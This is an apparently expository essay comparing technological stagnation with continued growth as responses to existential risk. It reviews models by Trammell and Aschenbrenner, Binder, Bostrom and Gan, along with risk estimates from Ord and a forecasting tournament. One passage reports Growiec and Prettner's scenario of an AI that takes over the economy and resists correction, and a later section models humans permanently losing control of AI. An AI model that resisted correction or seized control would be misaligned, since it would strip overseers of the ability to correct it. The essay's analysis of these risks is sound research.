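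Under some of these more general formulas, the planner lets consumption stop growing even though technology continues to advance, because making people richer is no longer worth the extra danger. Greater concern for the future can cause this, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that their framework can accommodate calls for an end to economic growth. But once consumption stops rising, the incentive to increase safety spending weakens, and the hazard usually doesn't fall to zero, even though the planner has made no mistake.

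### Whether anyone will buy the safety

The most serious objection is that no single planner decides how much humanity spends on safety. Safety from extinction is a global public good, because a country that pays for it also protects everyone else. Thorstad points out that even the largest countries bear only a fraction of the world's risk, so each would rather let others pay. Voters and politicians also neglect the distant future, and cognitive biases and short election cycles make this worse.

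In the model, even an impatient planner, who discounts the future by 2% a year, eventually makes humanity safe. But the model does not account for the division of the world into countries, which can be much more damaging than impatience.

To see how much this matters, suppose the simulated world is divided into twenty equal countries. Each chooses its own safety spending and counts only the benefit to its own people, but the hazard depends on what they all do. Everything else stays the same.

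| | One planner | Twenty separate countries |
|---|---|---|
| Years until safety spending begins | 25 | about 135 |
| Peak hazard per year | 0.18% | about 1.6% |
| Chance of long-run survival | 65% | about 2% |

The divided world still has a Kuznets curve, since each country eventually becomes rich enough to pay for safety on its own. But the countries wait more than a century longer than a single planner would, and the hazard peaks at about nine times its peak under the planner. In this example, cooperation raises the chance of survival by about 63 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for a ten-year leap in technology.

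Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that imperfect policy can weaken or reverse their conclusions. They argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails so badly and for so long that the harm outweighs the extra safety that wealth eventually brings. The case of the twenty countries partly supports their argument, because faster progress would still improve the countries' chance of long-run survival by moving them through the dangerous levels of technology more quickly.

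Halting is safer over shorter periods. If the twenty countries continue, they have an even chance of suffering a catastrophe within about 130 years, compared with about 640 years if they all halt today and never spend anything on safety. Someone who expects governments to keep failing to cooperate could therefore prefer stagnation because it makes the next several centuries safer, even though it would remove the remaining 2% chance of surviving forever.

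Governments also spend money on things that increase the danger. They build nuclear weapons because they fear one another, and greater wealth lets them build more. A planner who cared equally about everyone would have no enemies and so would build none. More concern for the future would not necessarily help, because rivals who care about the next thousand years have a stronger reason to fight over who controls that future.

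*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft by Currie (2026), models competition of this kind. In its first model, competitors who gain consumption by racing eventually stop once they are rich enough, as the Kuznets argument suggests, but the result is often worse than they could have achieved by cooperating. In a second model, teams racing to build powerful AI may invest too little in safety, though trust between them and a large lead for the team in front both help. These results are theoretical and don't show how rich real competitors would have to be before they stopped.

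### Whether wealth is what governments lack

In the simulation, spending nothing on safety today is the right choice because the world is not yet rich enough to justify the sacrifice. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley disagree in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), arguing that governments are doing far too little even if one discounts the future at a conventional rate.

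Shulman and Thornley put the chance of an existential catastrophe over a decade at 1.85%, and estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending in that decade would lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points, or about a twentieth of the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this spending is only 0.064% of the world's expected consumption over the period.

They calculate from these figures that β would have to be above 86, whereas their simulation uses 2. They take the estimate only as evidence that the first sacrifices are especially effective, and warn that they can't tell from it whether one exponent fits every level of spending. The baseline risk also comes from Ord's educated guesses, although the estimate of β depends only on the proportion of that risk the spending would remove.

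In the model, the gap changes what the planner should do today. If β were 87 at every level of spending, the planner would already be giving up about 3.5% of the world's consumption, roughly $2.5 trillion a year, and would have cut today's hazard by about 95%. That is unrealistic, because the first $400 billion would probably buy the cheapest improvements and later spending would achieve less per dollar. But even a much smaller β could justify starting to spend now.

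Spending on safety is hard to measure. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant effort because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of many programs that also prevent smaller disasters. They argue that the share of possible consumption people give up for safety has only risen as technology has advanced, and note that three centuries ago hardly anyone had conceived of humanity destroying itself.

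That trend fits the Kuznets curve, but it doesn't show that wealth caused the change. People may have started spending on safety because they invented nuclear weapons and learned what the weapons could do. And if Shulman and Thornley are right, the world can already afford much more protection than it buys. Extra wealth might still lead governments to spend more on safety, but better institutions could do the same without new technology.

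### When growth keeps raising the hazard

Growiec and Prettner study a future in which greater wealth does not make humanity safer. The "p(doom)" in their title stands for the probability that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. In one of their scenarios, an AI system takes over the economy and tries to serve human welfare, but its makers fixed its goals before anyone noticed that growth was creating a new danger. The system therefore spends nothing to prevent that danger and resists correction.

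They consider a hazard equal to ε × log(C), where ε measures how strongly consumption raises it. If consumption grows exponentially, this hazard rises by the same amount every year. Extinction is certain, and if C starts at 1, humanity can expect to survive for

√(π / (2εg))

years after the takeover, where g is the growth rate. If ε is 0.001, that is about 177 years when the economy grows by 5% a year and 89 years when it grows by 20%. Making growth four times as fast halves humanity's expected lifespan. Halting growth early would keep the hazard low for much longer, though it would not remove it.

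Growiec and Prettner assume no safety spending, so their calculation doesn't show that a real AI system would behave this way. They expect the Kuznets curve to return if people can correct the system's goals, because the system would then take the growing danger into account. The curve would also be missing under any other guardian that did not spend more on safety as the world became richer.

Their work also shows that the preferences behind the Kuznets curve can justify refusing risky growth. They ask how large a chance of immediate extinction a planner should accept in return for AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept at most about 0.28%, which they misprint in one passage as 0.0028%. With γ at 1, the limit is about 45%.

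As in Jones's models, people with the higher γ gain little from becoming vastly richer and lose almost everything if they die. This makes them willing to pay for safety, but also unwilling to accept a technology that might kill them, even if it would make the survivors rich enough to be safe.

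## How dangerous today's level of technology is

How long a technologically stagnant society is likely to last depends on how dangerous its existing technology is. If the risk of its destruction is 1% per century, it has about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years; at 10% per century, the chance is about 35%. Some published estimates are below 1% and others are above 10%, and many combine present risk with risk expected in the future.

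### Why a forecast for the century doesn't describe a halted society

Besides Ord's one in six, *High risk, low reward* cites two other high estimates. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for extinction by 2100, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance of civilizational collapse by 2100. Thorstad's assumption of a constant 20% risk per century is a reasonable way to explore what such pessimism implies, but it would greatly exaggerate the danger of stagnating at today's level of technology if most of the risk comes from technology nobody has built yet.

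In Ord's forecast, most of the existential risk comes from technology that did not yet exist in 2020. The table sorts the figures in *The Precipice* by whether the dangerous technology existed by then, a grouping Ord does not make himself.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next century | Did the technology exist in 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human goals | 10% | no |
| Unforeseen and other human-made dangers | about 5% | mostly not |
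| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | partly |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | yes |
| Climate change | 0.1% | yes |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | yes |

In Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, the three causes that clearly belong to existing technology add up to 0.3%, less than a fiftieth of the total. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability".

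In an online discussion with Trammell, a reader of the growth paper said they suspected that current technology carries little existential risk. Starting from Ord's figures, the reader removed the risks from AI and unforeseen dangers, reduced the risk from engineered pandemics by an uncertain amount, and concluded that a halt would lower the century's risk from about 19% to between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied that most of the 19% comes from developments Ord expects later in the century, so it does not measure today's hazard. Trammell guessed that most of today's hazard comes from existing nuclear stockpiles, existing climate instability and the like, and little from research now under way, so if the hazard is 1% a century, a halt might lower it only to 0.8%.

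Trammell and the reader expect a halted society to face about the same danger, since Trammell's 0.8% lies within the reader's range. They seem to disagree more than they do because the reader compares that danger with the forecast for the whole century, while Trammell compares it with the danger today. A halt could therefore barely change people's safety this year and still prevent most of the risk that Ord expects by 2120.

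Trammell chose 1% only as an illustration, and the 0.8% figure comes from reading "most" as 80%. The simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner uses Stern's much higher figure of 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% a century. Stern assumed that figure to set a discount rate for climate policy and did not derive it from estimates of particular dangers, so it can't be used to work out how much of the risk comes from existing technology.

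### Engineered pandemics and growing arsenals

Engineered pandemics account for nearly all the spread in the reader's range, from 0.3% to 4%. Scientists can already make some pathogens deadlier or more transmissible, and they could continue to do so if invention stopped. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory, and that this kind of research continues much as before. Known techniques also spread to people with less skill and simpler equipment, so a society could become more dangerous even after it stopped inventing.

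The same is true of nuclear weapons. Ord had kept his estimate for nuclear war low partly because scientists know of no way that a war with current arsenals would lead to human extinction. But he now expects the arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot, and governments can build more warheads with technology from the last century. He also cited the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia, and the loss of a donor that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace.

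Ord thinks the risk from climate change has fallen. Emissions are well below the worst path that scientists used to consider, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide has narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He says that people lowered the risk by cutting emissions, while the research on warming showed that it had been lower all along. He gave no new probabilities for any of these dangers, so his 2020 figures are still his most recent breakdown.

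### The natural background

Even if a technologically stagnant society gave up every dangerous technology, it would still face asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the length of time humans have already survived to estimate how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be.

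*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Applying the same one-in-ten test to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives the bound of 1 in 870,000 a year.

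This last figure is an upper bound on the natural hazard. The true value could be a tenth as large and fit the same record even better. The figure also depends on counting the survival of the whole genus as humanity's own, although every other species in it has died out. Readers who object to this can use the bound of 1 in 87,000 instead.

This record could be misleading, because only species that survive long enough to study fossils can examine it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long it takes to reach that stage. If the hazard had been very high, most of the few species that reached it would have done so unusually quickly, so they would have a much shorter history than humans do. In the simplest model, correcting for this effect raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The record is uninformative only if reaching that stage takes an almost fixed time of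 nearly 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible.

The method works badly for dangers that people have created. Humanity has survived 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, and over that period the one-in-ten test rules out only hazards above about 2.8% a year. Humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving this long if the hazard had been Stern's 0.1% a year throughout, and a 99.9% chance if it had been a hundred times smaller. Survival since 1945 is therefore almost no help in choosing between the two rates.

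Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to argue that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the paper's most cautious upper bound for natural risk. But few years are like 1962. Averaged over the 81 years, one such crisis adds about 1 in 240,000 a year. There are also no data to support the assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction.

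### What the forecasting tournament found

The most systematic figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

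The tournament's questions covered several dates, so the near future can be separated from later decades. The table combines medians from an account by Hadshar and the institute with medians from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* "Extinction" here includes a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
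| Extinction from AI | superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of people | superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of people | nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

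In the top row, the risk up to the end of 2030 is about 0.0012% a year, or 1 in 80,000. After that it is about twelve times as high. A society that stayed at the earlier rate would face a risk of about 0.12% a century, far below the 1% that superforecasters gave for the period to 2100. This is the best available evidence that existing technology is fairly safe. But a little new technology could still arrive by 2030, so the figure is only a rough estimate of the risk if technology stopped advancing.

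Superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons kill over a tenth of humanity at about 0.06% a year until 2050, and nuclear experts put it at 0.12%. The yearly risk is fairly steady, as expected if it comes from an existing stockpile. If technology stopped advancing for a thousand years and these rates held, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 46% by the superforecasters' estimate and 71% by the experts'. The chance of extinction is far smaller, and the superforecasters place most of it after 2050. They may expect larger arsenals, more nuclear powers or new technology to make a later war harder to survive. A world whose technology had stopped advancing might therefore go through several terrible wars without an existential catastrophe.

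Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree on the risk from nuclear weapons, at 0.1% and 0.074%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 26 for AI and by a factor of more than 300 for engineered pathogens, which the superforecasters put at only 0.01% by 2100. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and include catastrophes that people survive, but this can hardly explain such large gaps. The risk to a society that halted at today's technology is therefore less disputed than the risk over the century, except for the risk from engineered pathogens, which are partly an existing danger.

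Newer work adds little about existing technology. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the journal publication of the tournament's results, but the forecasts date from 2022. Gan's 2026 scenario concerns AI that a company has yet to develop, and gives no estimate of the danger from existing systems.

### How the choice of figure changes the verdict

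Suppose that if humanity keeps developing technology, it faces Ord's one-in-six risk over the next century and no risk after that. It then has an 83% chance of surviving forever. The table shows how a society that halts development compares, under different estimates of the risk it faces.

| Hazard in the halted society | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Years until its odds of survival fall below 83% |
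|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year (ceiling on natural risk) | 99.9% | 98.9% | 159,000 |
| 0.12% a century (superforecasters' rate to 2030) | 98.8% | 88% | 15,000 |
| 0.3% a century (Ord's existing dangers) | 97% | 74% | 6,100 |
| 1% a century (Trammell's illustration) | 90% | 37% | 1,800 |
| 4% a century (the reader's upper figure) | 66% | 2% | 450 |
| 0.1% a year (Stern) | 37% | 0.005% | 180 |

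Halting is eventually fatal in every row of the table. But at Stern's figure the halted society falls behind in less than two centuries, while at Ord's figure for existing dangers it stays ahead for longer than recorded history. Someone who wanted to protect the next fifty generations could reasonably oppose a halt at Stern's figure and favor one at Ord's.

The danger of continuing to develop technology matters just as much. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at only 1%. If humanity were safe after that, a society that halted and faced the yearly risk they forecast to 2030 would take about 820 years to build up more risk than one that continued, instead of the 15,000 years implied by Ord's view of the future. People who think both dangers are small therefore have less reason to halt than people who accept the superforecasters' view of the present and Ord's view of the future.

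### When the halt comes

The reader was much less worried about a halt now than about one just after the invention of something dangerous that did nothing for growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation illustrates how much the date can matter. Its hazard in 1949 is only about 0.024% a year. If nobody ever spent anything on safety, a society that halted then would last about 4,200 years on average, compared with about 930 for one that halted today and 560 for one that halted 25 years from now, when the hazard peaks.

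The real hazard can change more abruptly than this smooth curve. Before Covid, according to Ord, nobody had developed a vaccine in less than ten years. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year of the outbreak. A halt in 2019 would have left the world with the research that makes viruses more dangerous but without the faster vaccines. Ord is also hopeful about sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen in waste water, and about ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, apparently without much harm to people. A society could still install these after a halt if they already worked well enough, but it could not improve them.

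Some known dangers come from technologies that don't exist yet. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for an end to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life, because human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to stop them. A halt would help only if it came before anyone made the bacteria, as with the easily made bombs in Bostrom's story.

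AI has changed how dangerous existing technology is faster than any other field has. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and systems reached it in July 2025. Ord noted in 2024 that language models were not inherently agents, which weakened the scenario he had feared most, but he expected that people would be able to turn them into agents, and they since have. Much of what forecasters counted as future technology in 2020 and 2022 now exists and would remain if progress stopped today, so their estimates of the risk from existing technology are probably too low for a society that stopped now.

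### Why the estimates are weak evidence

Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against a series of past cases or, as Sagan says in a remark quoted in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, verified by experiment. Instead, people usually trust those who forecast other things well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* tested this approach in 2025, when the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

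In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought that this affected experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test them for it. Even an effect a thousandth as large would change their estimates a thousandfold.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only 13 nuclear experts answered the question about nuclear extinction. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease as well, which suggests that general attitudes to risk shaped their answers. The experts and superforecasters argued for four months, with prizes for persuasion, but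 neither group changed its estimates much.

The tournament's extinction forecasts are also hard to apply to a society whose technology has stopped advancing, because participants were forecasting the future they actually expected, and none of the extinction questions supposed such a halt. To estimate the risk in that case, a forecaster would have to predict what governments would do over many centuries with the weapons they already have, and whether laboratories would keep using dangerous techniques once they could no longer hope to discover anything new.

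## Whether waiting can make later technology safer

People who want to slow technology down usually expect the extra time to make the next invention less dangerous, because researchers might understand it better by then or governments might have agreed on how to control it. A slower society can be better prepared for each new danger if protection improves over time as well as through new technology. But if people become safer only by developing technology, waiting exposes them to present dangers for longer, with no gain in safety.

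### When protection improves with time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example that reverses their usual result. The hazard rate is A × x, where A is the danger that technology creates and x is the fraction that remains after people protect themselves. A grows like (1 + t)^k, where a higher k means faster progress. The fraction x shrinks like 1/(1 + t)² whatever happens to technology. They suggest this decline could represent policies and tools that keep improving by themselves.

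The hazard is therefore (1 + t)^(k−2). The cumulative hazard over all time is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and infinite if k is 1 or more. A society that sped up from k = 0.5 to k = 1.5 would therefore be certain to suffer a catastrophe that it might otherwise have avoided.

The table applies this to a hazard that starts at 0.1% a year, with t measured in centuries.

| Progress of technology | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
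|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halted (k = 0) | 95.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| Slow (k = 0.5) | 94.3% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Faster (k = 1) | 93.3% | 78.7% | 63.0% | 0 |
| Fastest (k = 1.5) | 92.0% | 62.9% | 16.4% | 0 |

In the example Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the halted society does best over every period. They use it only to show that acceleration can be harmful, but it also shows that a permanent halt need not be fatal. Their proof that a permanent halt is fatal assumes that only technology can change the hazard.

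Some protection seems to come with time. Laboratory staff learn from accidents, and governments that have avoided war for decades may come to trust each other. But these improvements would have to continue indefinitely to permanently protect a society whose technology has stalled, because a constant risk, however low, only delays catastrophe. Protection can also weaken as treaties expire and people forget why they adopted a precaution.

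Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast this with the opposite extreme, in which people choose how much protection to buy as technology makes them richer. Faster progress then usually makes them safer. In practice, protection surely comes from both sources, but nobody has measured how much comes from each.

### Choosing which technologies come first

Bostrom recommends holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy called "differential technological development". *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* recommends it too.

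Suppose that the hazard is 0.1% a year, that in 60 years a new way to engineer pathogens will raise it to 0.5%, and that in 100 years a defense will eliminate it.

| Policy | Dangerous technique arrives | Defense arrives | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | year 60 | year 100 | 77% |
| Pause everything for ten years | year 70 | year 110 | 76% |
| Double the speed of everything | year 30 | year 50 | 88% |
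| Hold back the dangerous technique | year 100 | year 100 | 90% |
| Bring the defense forward | year 60 | year 60 | 94% |

Changing the order of the two technologies helps more than doubling the speed of both. The general pause does slight harm because it adds ten years of the existing danger without changing the forty-year gap before the defense arrives.

The order is harder to change when technologies are tied together, like some of the balls in Bostrom's urn. If researchers need the dangerous technique to build the defense, and building it takes them 40 years, holding the technique back until year 100 delays the defense until year 140. The chance of reaching safety falls to 74%, which is lower than if the technique were not held back.

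### How long to wait before a dangerous launch

Sometimes a technology that could protect humanity is also dangerous. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might destroy humanity or protect it from all other threats. In 2021, Binder proposed a simple model of whether to launch one or wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarizes it as a trade-off between the background risk that builds up while people wait and the one-time risk of launching the system.

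Let h be the background hazard and q(T) the chance that a launch after T years ends in catastrophe. If a successful launch ends all further danger, humanity's chance of long-run survival is

P(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − q(T))

Waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion h each year. It raises the second factor if the launch is becoming safer. People should therefore wait as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportional terms, by more than h a year. If the launch risk falls at a constant proportional rate r, the best time to launch is when

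q = h/(h + r)

Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 5% of its value each year, so that r is about 0.051. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, people should launch when the risk has fallen to 1.9%, which takes about 46 years. With a background hazard of 1% a year, they should launch at 16%, after about four years.

| Years of waiting | Survival if the background hazard is 0.1% a year | Survival if it is 1% a year |
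|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| 10 | 87.1% | 79.6% |
| 46 | 93.7% | 61.9% |
| 100 | 90.4% | 36.7% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 13.5% |

The best wait adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of survival at the higher background hazard, but removes more than two-thirds of the total risk at the lower one. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of the background hazard for the years to 2030, about 0.0012% a year, should wait about 130 years. People who disagree about how dangerous the world already is will therefore also disagree about whether to wait for years or for generations.

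The model assumes that waiting lowers the launch risk. If the launch risk never fell, waiting would only add background risk, and the best policy would be to launch at once, however high the launch risk was. Even a 99% chance of catastrophe would be acceptable, because a constant background hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually. This is the same gamble on a safe period as before, and someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years has the same reason to reject it.

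Research might also remove only part of the danger. Suppose half of the 20% launch risk can never be removed and the other half falls by 5% a year. With the lower background hazard, the best wait shortens from 46 years to 34, and the chance of survival falls from 94% to 85%.

The people who decide when to launch may also have different priorities from humanity. A government that put the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year would want to launch after four years, when launching still carried a 16% risk. If the background hazard for humanity was 0.1% a year, that decision would lower humanity's chance of survival from 94% to 83%.

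### When only people now alive count

Bostrom asks in a paper when to launch superintelligence if the aim is to give people now alive the longest and best lives. He likens the launch to risky heart surgery, not Russian roulette. The patient may die on the table but can expect many more years if the operation succeeds, while refusing it means facing a small daily risk of death that adds up over time.

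People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

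The 97% threshold comes from the fact that individuals die anyway, so it is not an estimate of how much extinction risk humanity should accept. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% background hazard used above. Bostrom is right that the alternative to surgery is fatal for each person, but earlier generations all died without humanity going extinct. The analogy therefore gives no reason to think that humanity itself has a fatal condition.

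Bostrom's basic timing formula matches Binder's, except that people can still die after a successful launch. But the two aims can lead to very different decisions. The table assumes a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and a background hazard for humanity of 0.1% a year.

| | Launch at the best time for people now alive | Launch at the best time for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
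| Years of waiting | 9 | 64 |
| Launch risk by then | 32% | 1.9% |
| Humanity's chance of survival | 68% | 92% |
| Life expectancy of people now alive | 774 years | 312 years |

Most people now alive would die during a 64-year wait. If they instead gave up only a tenth of the 774 years, they could wait about 22 years, by which time the launch risk would have halved to 16%. This would raise humanity's chance of survival from 68% to 82%. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive, and only a little about future generations, could therefore favor a wait more than twice as long.

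Bostrom also tries models in which people discount the future, expect better lives after the launch, or value extra years less as their lives get longer. The best waits are usually short. With a launch risk of 20% and a discount rate of 3%, people should launch at once if safety work lowers the risk by only 1% a year, because waiting gains too little. They should wait 2.6 years if it lowers the risk by 10% a year, but less than ten months if it lowers the risk by 99% a year, because most of the risk is soon gone.

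Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, because they could then test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work. He therefore recommends developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. On this view, much of the improvement in safety depends on having the technology, and the pause gives researchers time to use it.

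In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. He adds that people now alive care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and that hardly anyone would accept a substantial risk of human extinction in return for living to 1,000. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anybody launched a superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He fears that policymakers will read the paper as a case for racing ahead, though Bostrom can always reply that it only works out what one moral view implies.

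Bostrom gave a similar reply to other critics in the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He would not defend this moral view as the correct one, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth studying. He pointed out that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. On the surgery analogy, he said the patient presumably makes the final decision and an analysis can inform it. He left how to minimize existential risk for possible future work.

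These replies defend the paper as an exercise, but they also limit what it can add to the argument about stagnation. One critic in the same discussion observed that, by this reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. If each generation may risk the whole future to lengthen its own lives, humanity is unlikely to last long. Bostrom's earlier work took the opposite perspective, and he notes that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

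### What a pause in AI development could achieve

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains in more detail how a pause might help. Gan models the period between the first AI that can fully automate software engineering and the first that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task. In this model, going through that period at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI.

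Those figures are judgments by AI Futures Project forecasters, and Gan says the scenario's numbers are "not estimates". Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of only 5 to 10%, though they don't cover exactly the same event.

In the model, operating an AI system carries a state risk, and training a stronger one adds a transition risk. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. At the usual level of effort, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The benefit of a short pause, per month, is

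m × A − w

where m is the rate at which safety knowledge grows, A is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the present system running. At the start, a month's research removes about 0.119 from the later risk, and waiting adds only about 0.002. By month 16 the value of a pause has turned negative. The system in use is already very dangerous by then, and little of the risk remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

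Gan's main policy takes advantage of this by having the company spend a year using all its computing power for safety research. The company then develops AI along the original path, a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, it needs only an eighth of the total for development instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% figure is calculated with safety research about a third less productive than in the main scenario. At the main scenario's productivity, the risk is 2%. A serious drawback is that customers get no AI services for 30 months.

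These results can't show that safety research would work this well, because Gan chose the 8.3% figure to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of outside risk assessors and government limits would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a year's pause at the start. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and Gan considers this the most important unknown. If safety research is too unproductive, no policy can keep the monthly hazard below a strict limit without delaying development by more than a year.

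The best time to pause depends on whether knowledge gained from weak systems still applies to strong ones. If it does, a year's pause at the very beginning is best, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% when the computing power for AI development is moved to safety research. If instead half of the knowledge becomes useless by the end, and the strongest systems make safety research three times as productive, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the beginning. This gives some support to Bostrom's preference for a late pause, but in this scenario choosing the wrong date adds far less risk than not pausing at all.

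### When a pause teaches nothing

Gan also considers the case where safety research produces no useful knowledge. Then, if development resumes at the speed it would have had anyway, a pause only adds months of exposure to the existing system. In the scenario, slowing development by limiting research, so that the whole period takes 30 months instead of 18, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

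A pause can still reduce the risk if computing power keeps growing while the company waits, because the company then gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A one-year pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative risk during the wait and removes 0.201 afterward, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the system in use during the wait is too dangerous.

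This benefit supports speed more than patience, because the pause helps only by letting the company move faster later, when each month is most dangerous. The argument also assumes that the hazard from training new systems rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply (ζ above 1), the rush after the pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom lists such a rush among the ways a pause could backfire.

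Gan's pause is also very different from stagnation. It stops one line of development for a year while researchers study safety and manufacturers keep adding computing power. A society that stopped all technological development would lose the extra computing power and perhaps much of the safety research.

### How a pause turns into stagnation

Unlike stagnation, a useful pause ends, and something important improves while it lasts. In Binder's model, a pause without any improvement lowers the chance of survival from the first day. A pause that never ends lowers it to zero, however much people learn, because they never use what they learn to end the background danger.

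The harm from waiting too long depends on the background hazard. In the example with a launch risk of 20%, the best wait is 46 years if the background hazard is 0.1% a year, but people could wait up to 223 years and still do no worse than if they had launched immediately. If the background hazard is 1% a year, that limit falls to about eight years. A long and badly timed pause is therefore acceptable only to someone who thinks the present world is fairly safe.

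Bostrom describes several ways a temporary pause could become permanent. People might put off the launch each time the date approached. The decision might always belong to people young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, even as each group grew old. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about delay under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

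A fixed end date would prevent this, but it would also force a launch even if the research had failed. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, people instead launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests and wait longer if it fails. This is more sensible than a fixed date, provided the system can eventually meet the required standard.

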